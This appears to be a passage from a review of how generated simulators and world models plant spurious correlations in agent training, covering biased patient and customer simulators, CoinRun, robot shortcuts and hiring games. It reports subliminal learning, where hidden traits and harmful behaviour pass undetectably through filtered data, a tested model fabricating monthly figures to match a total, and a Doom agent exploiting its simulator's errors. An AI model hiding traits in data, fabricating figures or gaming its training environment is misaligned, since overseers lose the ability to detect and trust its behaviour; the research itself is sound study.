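Medical schools use language models to play patients for students to interview. *AI Patient Simulators Train Doctors on Biased Stereotypes* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a medRxiv preprint that audits one such use, in which the student decides whether a patient needs a drug that prevents HIV infection. The researchers varied six demographic factors in a factorial design with 216 combinations and ran 20 conversations for each, 4,320 in total. Every conversation used the same questions.

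The model included anal sex, a risk factor for HIV, in 100% of the cases it wrote for gay men, 83% for bisexual men and 3% for heterosexual men. Together, the six demographic factors explained 32% of the variation in the patients' overall sexual risk. That figure works like a partial-input test for a numerical outcome, since it measures how much of that variation someone could predict without asking the patient anything about sex.

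Yesil writes that the model exaggerated clinical reality, but gives no real-world rates to compare with these numbers. Sexual behaviour does differ with sexual orientation, so part of the correlation is real. The 100% figure is a problem even without a precise reference, because no gay man at low risk appears. A student or an AI agent trained on these patients could skip the question about behaviour without losing any information. Education also predicted the patients' socioeconomic status, with an adjusted R² of 0.59. The two are also correlated in reality, so this figure is hard to interpret without a reference value.

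The most useful result for auditors is that the simulator's two stages had opposite biases, which cancelled out in the complete simulation. The first stage writes a case, and the second generates the patient's answers from it. The first stage gave women higher alcohol use, while the second portrayed them as drinking less. An auditor who examined only the finished conversations would have found no link between sex and drinking and might have cleared both stages. If a developer then replaced the second-stage model with a less biased one, the bias from the written cases would reappear. An agent that could both read the patient's file and talk to the patient might also learn the two biases separately.

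Demographics predicted five of the nine improvised answers in the complete simulation but only two with control cases, which suggests that much of the association came from the written case. The audit covers one medical decision, and the preprint hasn't been peer reviewed. No medical students or AI agents trained on the cases in the study, so it provides evidence only about what the simulator adds.

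Designers can encourage such correlations by asking for believable characters. *SAGE* (Shea, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes a user simulator for testing sales and shopping agents. Each simulated customer has demographic features, personality traits and business details such as a budget. Most features have a fixed list of possible values, but the language model makes up values for others, such as the budget, to suit the company's products. The system chooses all the values together so that they fit one another, as a person's job should fit their industry.

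The same step could also match a customer's budget to their sex, or an impatient manner to their age. The requirement doesn't separate facts that must agree from details that merely sound right together. Two human raters scored SAGE's customers at 2.85 out of 3 for coherence, the same score as real people. They were judging whether each remark followed from the conversation so far, so their ratings can't reveal a stereotype. A stereotyped customer may be coherent, and the pattern shows up only in a comparison of many customers.

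### Simulated customers compared with real ones

Instead of using published statistics, an audit can put real people in the simulator's place. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) did this with τ-Bench, a widely used test in which an agent handles customer requests such as returns and order changes, and a language model normally plays the customer. An attempt succeeds if the agent leaves the shop's database in the correct final state and gives the customer all the required information.

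The researchers ran each of the 115 retail tasks five times with GPT-4o as both agent and customer. They sorted the tasks into six levels by the number of successful runs, from zero to five, and picked three tasks from each level. People in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria then each played the customer in four tasks, with GPT-4o still as the agent. Before the study, the researchers removed cues about the customer's identity and manner from the instructions, so simulated and human customers started with the same neutral brief.

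They measured the mismatch with a version of *expected calibration error*,

ECE = Σ w_i |h_i − s_i|,

where h_i is the agent's success rate with human customers at level *i*, s_i is its success rate with simulated ones, and w_i is the share of the human conversations at that level. The error is zero only if the two rates agree at every level.

The agent succeeded 45.2% of the time with US participants, close to the simulated rate, which is 50% by construction because the six levels run evenly from 0% to 100%. The calibration error was still 15.1 points. The agent succeeded with 30.8% of people on tasks where it had always failed with the simulated customer, and with only 39.0% on tasks where it had succeeded 60% of the time.

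Luck in sorting the tasks probably explains part of the first difference. If an agent completes a task 30% of the time, it will fail all five runs about one time in six, which puts the task in the bottom level even though it isn't impossible. Such tasks would look easier in any new set of conversations, with or without people. This explanation works less well for tasks at the 60% level, where luck could have pushed the original score in either direction. With only three tasks per level, though, a single unusual task can change a result substantially.

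The researchers also grouped the US participants by age and dialect. The dialect groups were white speakers of Standard American English and Black speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE). Most groups had about 40 people, but the group of AAVE speakers aged 55 or over had only 22.

| Human customers | Agent's success rate (%) | Calibration error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard American English, 18–34 | 49.2 | 13.0 |
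| Standard American English, 35–54 | 52.2 | 11.3 |
| Standard American English, 55+ | 52.1 | 14.5 |
| AAVE, 18–34 | 41.0 | 18.9 |
| AAVE, 35–54 | 39.9 | 21.6 |
| AAVE, 55+ | 33.4 | 20.5 |
| India, 18–34 | 46.2 | 18.9 |
| Kenya, 18–34 | 43.5 | 15.6 |
| Nigeria, 18–34 | 43.7 | 17.6 |

Overall, the agent succeeded with 50.6% of Standard American English speakers and 39.4% of AAVE speakers. The gap remained statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. The differences between countries were not significant.

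The simulated success rates are the same in every row because the simulator uses one generic customer for everybody, so the calibration errors differ only because the people differ. Seshadri and colleagues therefore found that the simulator leaves out variation, which is a different fault from adding a spurious correlation. They didn't test whether a model playing an older AAVE speaker would add other traits, as the patient simulator did. Missing variation could still lead to a spurious correlation later. If a developer mixed simulated conversations with a few hundred real ones, and the real ones happened to contain most of the difficult cases, an informal style would become a sign of difficulty.

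An agent's results with one simulated customer also may not hold with another. With GPT-4o as the agent, the success rate on all the retail tasks was 67.0% when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Sonnet 4.5 did. The researchers couldn't tell whether the newer model was a more capable customer or had seen the test's tasks in its training data.

### Simulated users who behave like assistants

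The mismatch arises partly because companies train language models to be helpful assistants, and the models keep acting like assistants when they play customers. Simulated customers in the τ-Bench study were more polite than people and asked more questions. *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (Jeong, Lee and colleagues, 2026) looks for the source of this behaviour inside the model.

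They took 720 real conversations between people and AI systems, spread evenly over 24 types. A model reflected on each conversation twice, once from the user's point of view and once from the assistant's. The researchers recorded the model's *activations*, the numbers that its internal layers compute, at the start of each reflection. They then averaged the difference:

v = mean of [h(d, user) − h(d, assistant)],

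where h(d, role) is the activation for conversation *d* in that role. Because both reflections concern the same conversation, the topic largely cancels out and the role remains. The result is a direction in the model's internal space, which the researchers call the *user role vector*.

Adding this vector to the activations while the model writes, a technique called *steering*, made its requests more like those of real users. Steering one layer of the open model Qwen 3.5 9B raised its average score for brevity, informality and gradual disclosure of information from 1.51 to 3.76 out of 5. Steering the other way lowered it to 1.05. Another language model gave the scores, and when the researchers checked its ratings against people's, the correlation was 0.80. They also compared the vector with directions for 20 assistant-like traits. Most pointed the opposite way, with "accommodating", "rational"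 and "cooperative" among the most opposed, although all the similarities were modest in size.

Real users often give up when an assistant makes mistakes. Jeong and colleagues tested whether models could predict this, using 735 conversations that users had abandoned at the eighth turn. GPT 5.4 predicted that the user would leave in 26% of them. The unsteered Qwen model predicted it in 48%, and strong steering raised the figure to 67%. The Qwen model named the correct turn in 4.4% of conversations both with and without steering. With strong steering, about 15% of its predictions put the departure at the first turn.

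Steering also exaggerated the traits in a user's profile. In simulated maths tutoring, it pushed the behaviour described in the profile an average of 17.9 percentage points beyond that of real users. A developer who used steering to correct a simulator's excessive helpfulness could therefore make it unrealistic in a different way.

Jeong and colleagues found that activity along the user role vector weakens as a simulated conversation goes on. This activity is stronger in more user-like simulations, so the decline suggests that simulated users become more assistant-like over time. The number of turns could then act as a spurious attribute. A simulated customer might be more cooperative at turn fifteen than at turn two, whereas a real customer who has spent fifteen turns on a refund may be close to leaving. An agent could learn to keep asking questions because simulated customers don't lose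 patience. The study trained no agents, so this effect remains a prediction.

### Cirrus Sleep, a fictional company

The Atlantic has reported on fictional workplaces for training AI agents. One is Cirrus Sleep, a pillow company invented by the technology firm Turing. Its imaginary employees regularly burn out and rarely take time off, according to *AI Companies Are Creating Fictional Workplaces to Train the Next Generation*, a summary of the report by the radio station WOWO.

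This looks like an unprompted choice by a language model trained on a lot of writing about start-ups, but its source is unknown. Turing's announcement, *Introducing CEO Bench* (Weichsel, 2026), states that "domain experts" authored the company and doesn't mention burnout or leave. The detail could have come from a specialist's instructions, a specialist's own writing or a model that filled in the personnel files. WOWO doesn't attribute it to any of these. The source affects the remedy, because a developer can change an instruction directly but has to look for a model's habit in everything else the model writes.

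A confirmed model habit creates a spurious correlation only if it varies with something else in the environment. If every employee at Cirrus Sleep is exhausted, an agent can't use exhaustion to predict how they differ. The company's more than 1,100 files include payroll, personnel records and a year of internal messages, so an auditor could check, for example, whether the employees who never take leave are also the ones whose figures are reliable. If so, an agent that has to choose between two conflicting spreadsheets might learn to trust the one from the employee who never takes leave.

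One company isn't enough to settle such a question, but Turing plans to extend Cirrus Sleep to four or five financial years and to build companies in other industries. An auditor could then check whether the reliable employees in those companies are also the exhausted ones.

Turing's quality checks test instead whether the simulated company is consistent with itself. Turing's staff make sure that the accounts match the bank statements, that the payroll matches the list of employees, and that any discrepancies are deliberate. Teams of language models then look for faults such as inconsistent instructions, and human experts settle disputes about them. A simulated company with overworked staff would still pass these checks if its records were consistent.

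One of the models that Turing tested on Cirrus Sleep needed monthly customer figures that didn't exist, so it made up a smooth series that added up to the correct annual total. Weichsel points out that no check on totals could detect the error. The graders caught it because their criteria covered where the figures had come from.

### What reading the data cannot catch

All these methods rely on a correlation being visible to someone who looks at the right columns. *Subliminal learning* is an exception, because a model acquires a trait from another model's output that seems unrelated to the trait. Cloud, Le and colleagues described it in *Subliminal Learning* (released in 2025 and published in Nature in 2026).

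In their best-known experiment, the researchers instructed a language model, the *teacher*, to love owls and had it continue sequences of numbers. They discarded every answer that contained anything except numbers in the required format, then trained a second copy of the original model, the *student*, on 10,000 of the remaining answers. The student named the owl as its favourite animal about 12% of the time before training and more than 60% of the time afterwards. In similar experiments, a teacher trained to write insecure code passed on harmful behaviour to its student, even after the researchers removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666. Neither people nor language models could reliably detect the traits by examining the data.

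The effect largely depended on the teacher and the student having the same base model, meaning the same network before the extra training. A short calculation shows why this matters. Let the teacher's weights differ from the shared starting point by a small change Δ, and let J be the matrix that converts small changes in weights into changes in output. The teacher's output then differs from the student's by JΔ. If the student trains to reduce the squared difference, its first step is proportional to JᵀJΔ. The product of that step with the teacher's change is

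Δ · JᵀJΔ = ‖JΔ‖²,

which can't be negative. The step therefore moves the student in the teacher's direction, or at worst not at all along it, whatever the subject of the data. A student with a different starting point has a different J, so the guarantee disappears.

The researchers confirmed the mechanism in a small network for recognising handwritten digits. The student saw only images of random noise and learned to match extra outputs of the teacher that had no assigned meaning. It then recognised more than half of real digits correctly, provided it had the same starting weights as the teacher.

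Many generated environments don't meet the conditions for subliminal learning. In Agent World Model, GPT-5 writes the software, and a separate model with 8 billion parameters learns from rewards instead of imitating GPT-5's text. The risk is greater when a developer has a model write example conversations and then trains a copy of that model to reproduce them. Using a generator with a different base model would remove the main condition, but any model can still learn an ordinary correlation from the text, such as frauds arriving at night.

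## Controlled experiments: agents trained on planted correlations

An audit can show that a generator sets most frauds at night, but not whether an agent trained on those frauds will rely on the time of day. Researchers can measure this with a *planted correlation*, a spurious correlation they put into training on purpose. They pair an attribute with the right action in a known share of the training situations, train the agent, then break the pairing and record what the agent does.

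Because experimenters plant the correlation themselves, they can train several agents in environments that differ only in its strength and compare the agents' behaviour. They also know which feature should determine the action, so they can be sure the correlation is spurious. These experiments provide evidence about how an environment shapes a policy, but not about how often generators produce environments like the planted ones.

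### CoinRun: a coin that never moved

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, a simple platform game for measuring how well agents play levels they haven't seen. A program builds each level from a random seed, so there are practically unlimited levels. The agent starts at the far left and must get past obstacles to reach a coin at the far right. Touching an obstacle ends the level, and the coin is the only source of reward.

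In the video game CoinRun, the obstacles differ in every level but the coin is always at the right-hand end, so an agent earns the same reward whether it pursues the coin or the end of the level. To separate the two goals, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on the usual levels and then tested them with the coin elsewhere. The agents still dodged enemies and jumped obstacles competently, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. The researchers call this *goal misgeneralisation*, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but pursues the wrong goal.

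Counting collected coins doesn't reveal the problem by itself, because an agent running to the right often hits the coin by accident. In *CoinRun* (2023), a later paper named after the game, an agent trained on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps collected the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The paper suggests that this small lead came from avoiding monsters and lava. When the trained agent missed the coin, it kept going right.

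Langosco and colleagues then varied the strength of the correlation by placing the coin at random in some of the training levels. They tracked how often agents died or got stuck separately from how often they reached the end without the coin. When the coin was placed at random in 2% of levels, the agents went for it far more often, and more often still when the share was larger.

This is a strong response to a small loss of reward. If an agent that runs right misses about 41% of moved coins, as in the 2023 paper, moving the coin in 2% of levels makes it lose fewer than one coin in a hundred. Training may still have corrected the habit because the coin is in plain view and takes almost no effort to reach. In the refund example, the agent could identify a fraud only by paying for a check, so it had a lasting reason to prefer the clock. The 2% figure can't be applied to a case like that.

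Researchers have since found that the exceptions don't need to cover every possibility. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and got the same failure when the coin's position was fixed. But an agent trained with coins spread evenly over the last 20% of each level could find coins anywhere.

A similar change worked less well in a maze. Langosco and colleagues trained a simulated mouse to find cheese that was always in the upper right corner, and it kept going to that corner after they moved the cheese. They then widened the region where the cheese could appear during training, from a size of one cell up to sixteen. The mouse kept relying on location until the region was quite large, even though the cheese was no longer always in the corner. The amount of variation needed to remove a shortcut therefore depends on the task.

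#### Which shortcut an agent takes

When two features always occur together in training, the reward can't determine which one the agent uses, so the agent uses whichever the network learns more easily. In another version of the maze, the goal was a yellow diagonal line. When the trained agent was then given a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, it went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials, which suggests it had learned the colour more firmly than the shape. Cases where the red line blocked the way to the gem were excluded. Colour is also one of the details that a generator is most likely to add without being prompted.

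The shortcut may also be hard to identify by examining the agent's networks. PPO, the training algorithm used here, also trains a network called the *critic* to estimate how much reward is still to come. In CoinRun, the critic's estimates were high near the end of a level whether or not a coin was visible. They peaked just before the end wall, which suggested that the agent had learned to seek the wall. Langosco and colleagues tested this by making the wall permeable. All 114 times the agent reached the wall, it went straight through and kept moving right. The policy and the critic had learned different shortcuts from the same levels, so relying on the critic to explain the policy would have misled a developer.

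These agents were small networks that learned from scratch in a game written by programmers, and no generative model had a part in it.

### Block lifting: a learned model that produces training data

In *Seeing is not Believing*, Ding, Shi and colleagues (2023) trained agents partly on data produced by a model, so their experiments come closer to training with a generator. They built eight tasks with planted correlations, four in a driving simulator and four with a simulated robot arm. In one driving task, the roads are busy by day and empty in the evening. In another, trucks always drive slowly and motorcycles always drive fast.

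In the block-lifting task, Lift, cubes on the left of the table are green and cubes on the right are another colour. Colour has no effect on how to pick up a cube. The researchers trained agents with this correlation, then tested them both with it and after altering it. They scaled the returns so that SAC, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm with no special protection against such correlations, scores 1.00 under the training conditions.

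When the pairing changed, SAC's return fell to 0.58. The table compares SAC with six other existing methods and with RSC-SAC, which Ding and colleagues developed. The last column shows the average of each method's eight results under altered conditions.

| Method | How it works | Lift, as in training | Lift, altered | All eight tasks, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | No protection | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.40 |
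| RMDP-G | Adds Gaussian noise to what the agent observes | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| RMDP-U | Adds uniform noise | 0.97 | 0.51 | 0.32 |
| ATLA | Trains against an adversary that alters observations | 0.94 | 0.61 | 0.39 |
| DBC | Looks for features that stay the same across situations | 0.27 | 0.12 | 0.27 |
| Active | Seeks out situations with uncertain outcomes | 0.99 | 0.35 | 0.38 |
| MoCoDA | Recombines parts of recorded situations | 0.79 | 0.46 | 0.25 |
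| RSC-SAC | Changes one variable and predicts the result with a causal model | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.91 |

Random noise made the problem worse in Lift. Noise prepares an agent for small errors in every measurement, but a cube with the wrong colour differs greatly from the training data in one respect. Generating new combinations isn't enough either. MoCoDA generates them using an estimate of which variables affect which, and it had the lowest average of all. Ding and colleagues gave it an approximate causal graph instead of the true one, which may partly explain its low average.

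#### How the causal model breaks the correlation

RSC-SAC takes a share of the agent's recorded experience and alters it. For a recorded situation *s*, it picks one variable *i*, such as the cube's colour, and looks for another recorded situation *s′* that maximises

(s_i − s′_i)² / Σ_{j≠i} (s_j − s′_j)².

The fraction is large when the two situations differ greatly in the chosen variable and little in everything else. The algorithm copies the value of that variable from *s′* into *s*. A cube on the left can then have the colour that the agent has so far seen only on the right.

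The recorded outcome belongs to the old situation, so a *transition model* has to predict a new one. This small world model takes the altered situation and the agent's action and generates the next situation and the reward. Ding and colleagues trained it on the agent's own experience, in which colour and position always went together. An ordinary network trained on such data can use colour as a substitute for position. If it then receives a green cube on the right, it may generate the outcome for a cube on the left, and the policy will learn from that outcome.

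The causal version includes a table G of ones and zeros that records which inputs may influence which outputs. Training minimises

prediction error + λ‖G‖,

where the second term charges the model for every connection it keeps. Colour should lose its connection because the cube's exact position already predicts the outcome, and in more detail than two colours could. This reasoning is less secure if the irrelevant attribute is as detailed as the relevant one. Both would then predict equally well, and the penalty alone couldn't tell the model which to drop.

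The researchers removed parts of the method one at a time to see which mattered. They report the following returns for two driving tasks under altered conditions. In Behavior, the other car drives aggressively in training and cautiously in the test. In Crossing, pedestrians obey the traffic light in training and disobey it in the test.

| Version | Behavior | Crossing |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 1.02 | 1.04 |
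| Without the causal table | 0.51 | 0.87 |
| Without any transition model | 0.41 | 0.89 |
| Without the rule for altering situations | 0.66 | 0.96 |
| SAC | 0.13 | 0.81 |

Without a transition model, the agent learned from altered situations paired with their old outcomes, which no longer matched. Adding an ordinary transition model did little better in Behavior and no better in Crossing, and the differences were well within the spread between runs. Adding the causal table raised the return to its full level in both tasks.

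Ding and colleagues attribute the result to the ordinary model, which "may still retain numerous spurious correlations" and pass them on. This is the closest laboratory case of a generative model passing a correlation to a policy, but they inferred this from the policy's returns and didn't measure the correlation in the model's output. The agent also kept learning from unaltered recordings that contained the same correlation, so the experiment can't show how much of the shortcut came from the model and how much from the recordings. The model learned its correlations from a few recorded variables in one simulator, whereas a commercial generator such as a language model brings associations from its training text.

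RSC-SAC's performance also depended on how much of the data was altered. With 1% altered, it was no more robust than SAC. It did well with 20% to 70% altered, but poorly under both training and test conditions with more than 80% altered.

### Robots that follow the camera angle

Robot policies often learn by copying recorded demonstrations instead of collecting rewards. In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) planted a correlation in such demonstrations. They recorded a real robot arm carrying out one instruction in front of one camera and a second instruction in front of another, then fine-tuned π0, a policy already trained on large collections of robot data, on the recordings. When they gave the second instruction in front of the first camera, the robot tended to carry out the first instruction, because it had learned to choose its task from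 the camera angle and ignore the words.

The robot succeeded 20% of the time with the cameras swapped. Human assessors scored how far the viewpoint led it to perform the wrong task, and gave it 0.6, where 0 means no shortcut. The researchers then added demonstrations of a third task recorded by both cameras. Success on the swapped tasks rose to 75% and the shortcut score fell to 0, although the new recordings didn't show either of the original tasks from the missing angle. In a separate trial, the researchers used an image model to redraw each recording from the other camera's position, which raised success to 55% and lowered the shortcut score to 0.15. A generative model can therefore help break a correlation if someone specifies which attribute to vary.

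#### Why more variety can strengthen a shortcut

Xing and colleagues measure the correlation with information theory. Let *u* be the features that should decide the action, such as the instruction, and *v* the ones that shouldn't, such as the viewpoint. H(u) is the variety of *u* in bits, and I(u,v) is the number of bits that one reveals about the other. Their measure is

Ī(u,v) = 2I(u,v) / [H(u) + H(v)].

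For two equally large sets of demonstrations that have no instruction and no viewpoint in common, it becomes

Ī(u,v) = 4 / (C + 4),

where C adds up the variety of *u* and *v* inside each set. If each set contains one task and one viewpoint, C is 0 and the measure is 1, its maximum. If each set has five equally common tasks, each contributes log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits, so C is 4.64 and the measure falls to 0.46.

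The fall is partly a matter of definition. I(u,v) is still one bit, because the viewpoint still reveals which set a recording comes from. Extra tasks still helped when the researchers tested the idea in simulation. A likely reason is that the viewpoint alone no longer identifies the task. It narrows the choice to five tasks, and the policy has to read the instruction to choose among them. Once the policy uses the instruction, the viewpoint gives no further information about the task. This fits the result for Diffusion Policy, which receives no instructions and whose shortcut didn't shrink when the objects' positions were varied.

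In one simulation, more variety had the opposite effect. The researchers increased the number of viewpoints from two to ten, but gave each task its own viewpoint. A small robot model called MiniVLA failed completely in new combinations of task and viewpoint. The added viewpoints made the data more varied, but they also made viewpoint a more precise shortcut for identifying the task. A generator could create the same problem by giving each of a thousand invented shops its own page design and refund rules. The agent could learn to recognise the design instead of reading the rules.

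Xing and colleagues also found signs of the problem in a dataset where nobody had planted a correlation. Open X-Embodiment contains more than a million robot recordings, combined from many smaller sets made by different laboratories. When three policies trained on it were told, in a simulator, to put a spoon on a towel, all three consistently tried to pick up a Coke can instead. The spoon task comes from one laboratory's recordings and the can from another's, so the policies had probably matched the scene to the wrong laboratory. The experiments with planted correlations make this explanation plausible but can't confirm it, and the researchers acknowledge that they haven't identified which visual details the policies used.

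### Language models trained on unreliable examples

Developers usually adapt a language model to its job after its main training, in a stage called *post-training*. *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues, 2025), a study from the data company Scale, compared three post-training methods. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to imitate example answers. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses pairs of answers and trains the model towards the better one in each pair. Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO) needs only a label marking each answer as good or bad.

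The researchers planted spurious correlations at two strengths, 10% and 90%, in synthetic tasks covering maths, instructions with constraints, and questions about documents. They used two kinds of flaw, called *feature ambiguity* and *distributional narrowness*. The stronger correlation often, but not always, made the models worse. None of the three training methods was best throughout. DPO and KTO could be relatively robust in maths, while SFT held up better in complex tasks that depended on a lot of context.

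The comparison is relevant to developers of simulated environments who save conversations from a simulator and later train a model on them. It suggests that the training method affects how much of a correlation the model learns, and that no method can be relied on to filter it out. The tasks didn't involve an agent acting over many steps, so they don't show whether an early shortcut would make later ones more likely. The comparison also covered only two correlation strengths, 10% and 90%, which is too few to locate a threshold between them.

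### An association without any correlation: the hiring simulation

All these experiments begin with a correlation in the training data, but an agent can also develop an association that its environment doesn't contain. In *Globally Inaccurate Stereotypes Can Result From Locally Adaptive Exploration*, the psychologists Bai, Fiske and Griffiths (2022) argued that people come to see differences between equal groups when they stop exploring too early. In *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested language models in a hiring game taken from this line of research.

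The model advises the mayor of a fictional city, whose residents come from four invented groups, the Tufa, Aima, Reku and Weki. In each of 40 rounds, it sees a vacancy, such as doctor or janitor, and picks one of four applicants, one from each group. It then learns whether the person succeeded in the job, and earns a point if they did. Every applicant has a 90% chance of success in every job, so any way of choosing earns 36 points on average, and an applicant's group gives no useful information.

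The jobs fall into four classes according to how much competence and warmth people associate with them. For each group *g*, let H(p_g) be the variety, in bits, of the job classes in which the model placed its members. Wu and colleagues define the *stratification index* as

SI = 2 − average of H(p_g).

It is 0 if every group is spread evenly over the four classes and 2 if each group appears in only one class. They ran the game 30 times for each model and prompt style.

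| Who did the hiring | Stratification index |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.25 |
| People | 0.84 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B, reasoning before each answer | 0.89 |
| Average of the leading models tested | 1.39 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, answering directly | 1.79 |
| OpenAI o3 | 1.83 |

Random choice scores above zero because each group gets only about ten jobs, which rarely split evenly across four classes. All the leading models sorted the groups more strictly than people did. Newer and larger models sorted them more strictly than their predecessors, although every model tested dates from 2025 or earlier.

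This can happen if an agent keeps hiring from the same group for a class of job until someone fails. With a 90% success rate, a group would last ten rounds on average before a failure. Each class has only about ten vacancies in the whole game, so the first group to succeed may keep the class almost to the end. With a 10% success rate, the agent would change groups after nearly every hire. Wu and colleagues found weaker sorting when they lowered the rate to 10%, though most models still sorted the groups more than random choice would. Raising the sampling temperature, which makes the models' answers more random, did not significantly reduce sorting in three of the four models they tested.

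The preferences might instead have come from associations with the invented names, or from the order in which the prompt lists the groups. To test this, the researchers measured how much the treatment of each group varied between runs. On average, it varied about as much for the models as for people (0.52 against 0.47), which suggests that most of the models' preferences formed during the game. But Claude Sonnet 4 scored only 0.30 when it answered directly, so some of its preferences may have been there from the start.

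In a further experiment, the models had to place refugees from four ethnic groups in Canadian cities, with each person's age and education drawn at random. Sorting by ethnicity fell by 0.43 when the models were given age, 0.59 when they were given education and 0.70 when they were given both. Hair colour and tattoo shape reduced it less. These drops may not reflect more careful reasoning, because the models could have moved the association from ethnicity to age or education.

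The hiring game didn't train any model. The preferences formed within a conversation and would disappear when it ended, unless the agent kept a memory or a developer used the records for training. As in policy confounding, an audit of the environment would find nothing wrong, since all four groups are equal there. Studies of planted correlations therefore need a control, because a trained agent may treat two groups differently for reasons other than its environment. Researchers can train a second agent on data without the correlation and compare the two.

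### Comparing the strengths and the effects

The experiments measure different things, so their results can't be compared on one scale. The table lists the strength of each correlation and its effect, and includes the web-search experiment by Yang and colleagues from the theory section.

| Experiment | Correlation in training | Behaviour after training |
|---|---|---|
| CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues | Coin at the end in every level | Agent runs to the end and usually ignores a moved coin |
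| CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues | Coin placed at random in 2% of levels | Agent goes for the coin far more often |
| Lift, Ding and colleagues | Colour always matches position | SAC's return falls from 1.00 to 0.58 |
| Robot arm, Xing and colleagues | Viewpoint always matches instruction | 20% success with the cameras swapped |
| Web search, Yang and colleagues | 80% or more of the examples with a cue need a search | 8 to 22 points more needless searches |
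| Web search, Yang and colleagues | 70% or fewer | About 2 points more at most |
| Post-training, Shuieh and colleagues | 90% compared with 10% | Often worse, but not always |
| Hiring game, Wu and colleagues | None | Stratification of 1.39, compared with 0.25 by chance |

In all three experiments that used a perfect correlation, the agent learned a shortcut. Weaker correlations gave less consistent results. In CoinRun, exceptions in 2% of levels did much to correct the agent, while in the web-search experiment the shortcut persisted even when 20% of the examples with the cue were exceptions. One difference is that missing a coin loses the agent the whole reward for a level, whereas a needless search lost it nothing, so training did not directly discourage needless searches. The amount of reward the agent loses by following the shortcut in the exceptions probably matters more than the number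 of exceptions.

Where the exceptions come from may also matter. In CoinRun, the game produced them, so their outcomes were correct. In RSC-SAC, a learned model had to predict the outcomes of altered situations, and altering 1% of the data had no effect. The tasks differ in too many other ways to attribute the different results to this alone, but developers who use a generator to produce counterexamples should check that the outcomes are correct.

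None of these studies based the strength of its planted correlation on measurements of a real generator. The experimenters chose perfect or near-perfect pairings because these make an effect easy to detect. Some generators may produce correlations nearly that strong, as the simulator in the HIV study did between sexual orientation and behaviour, but no agent trained on its cases. To connect audits of generators with training experiments, researchers would have to measure a correlation in a generator's output, plant it at the same strength, and train one agent with it and one without.

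## Training in generated video and 3D scenes, testing outside them

Most of the planted correlations described so far were in hand-coded environments. A world model instead learns its environment from recordings, so its correlations depend on what those recordings contain. Robotics researchers now train policies inside world models and then run them on real robots, which shows whether the learned behaviour carries over.

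### How a policy trains inside a world model

Trial and error on a real robot is slow, expensive and sometimes dangerous. In *World Models as an Intermediary between Agents and the Real World*, Yang (2026) argues that agents should therefore do most of their practice in a world model and use the real world mainly for collecting data and testing. Yang defines a world model broadly, as three learned parts: one predicts what the agent will observe after an action, one scores the result, and one supplies realistic tasks and starting scenes.

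The procedure of Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Ctrl-World*, shows how training works in practice. They took an existing video generator and trained it further on DROID, a collection of 95,599 recordings of a robot arm in 564 scenes. They then used the resulting world model to improve a robot policy called π0.5:

1. The policy receives a starting image and an instruction, such as putting a glove in a box.
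2. It chooses about one second of movement.
3. The world model receives that movement, the current image and seven earlier frames, and generates what the robot's three cameras would see next.
4. The policy receives the last generated images and chooses its next movement, and so on until the episode ends.
5. A person watches the generated video and judges whether the task succeeded.
6. The researchers fine-tune the policy to reproduce its own actions from the successful videos.

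*WMPO* (Zhu, Yan and colleagues, 2025) uses reinforcement learning for the last step. The policy makes several attempts inside the world model, and training favours the actions from the better ones. Other methods start from the video. DreamGen, described in the survey *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026), generates a video of a robot doing a task and then infers the movements that would have produced it. According to the survey, such synthetic experience fails mainly because the actions don't match the video.

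The world model can learn a spurious correlation from the recordings it trains on. It learns to predict the frames that followed each action, using any visible detail that helps. Suppose a laboratory filmed most of its red cups during a week when the gripper was worn. Red cups slipped in 40% of the recorded grasps and blue cups in 10%, although a gripper in good condition holds both equally well. If the wear doesn't show on camera, the model's best prediction for a red cup is a 40% chance of slipping. Red cups then slip four times as often as blue ones in the model, and a policy trained in it may learn to squeeze red cups harder or avoid them.

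Keeping only the successful videos would add another correlation. If half the simulated attempts involve red cups and half involve blue, and 60% of the red-cup attempts succeed compared with 90% of the blue-cup attempts, then blue cups appear in 60% of the videos the policy learns from. The policy would get less practice with red cups because the world model wrongly predicts that they slip.

### An agent that exploited its simulator

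The best-known failure of training in a world model has a different cause. *World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) trained an agent entirely inside a learned copy of a level from the video game Doom. Monsters throw fireballs across a room, and the agent scores a point for each time step it survives, up to 2,100. The researchers recorded 10,000 games played with random actions. One network compressed each frame into 64 numbers, and another learned to predict the next 64 numbers and whether the agent would die. An evolutionary algorithm then trained a controller with only 1,088 parameters to survive longer in the predicted game.

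In early experiments, the controller found a way of moving that stopped the simulated monsters from shooting at all in some games. When a fireball began to form, the controller could make it disappear by moving a certain way. Nothing like this happens in the real game. The controller could also read the simulator's internal state, which made the simulator's errors easier to exploit. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) retells the episode under the heading "Playing the Model, Not the Game".

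Ha and Schmidhuber tried to prevent this by raising the *temperature*, a setting that makes the model's predictions more random. They trained a controller at each of five temperatures and ran each one 100 times in the real game. The table gives the average scores and the spread between games.

| Temperature | Score in the simulator | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
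| 0.50 | 2060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |
| Random play | – | 210 ± 108 |

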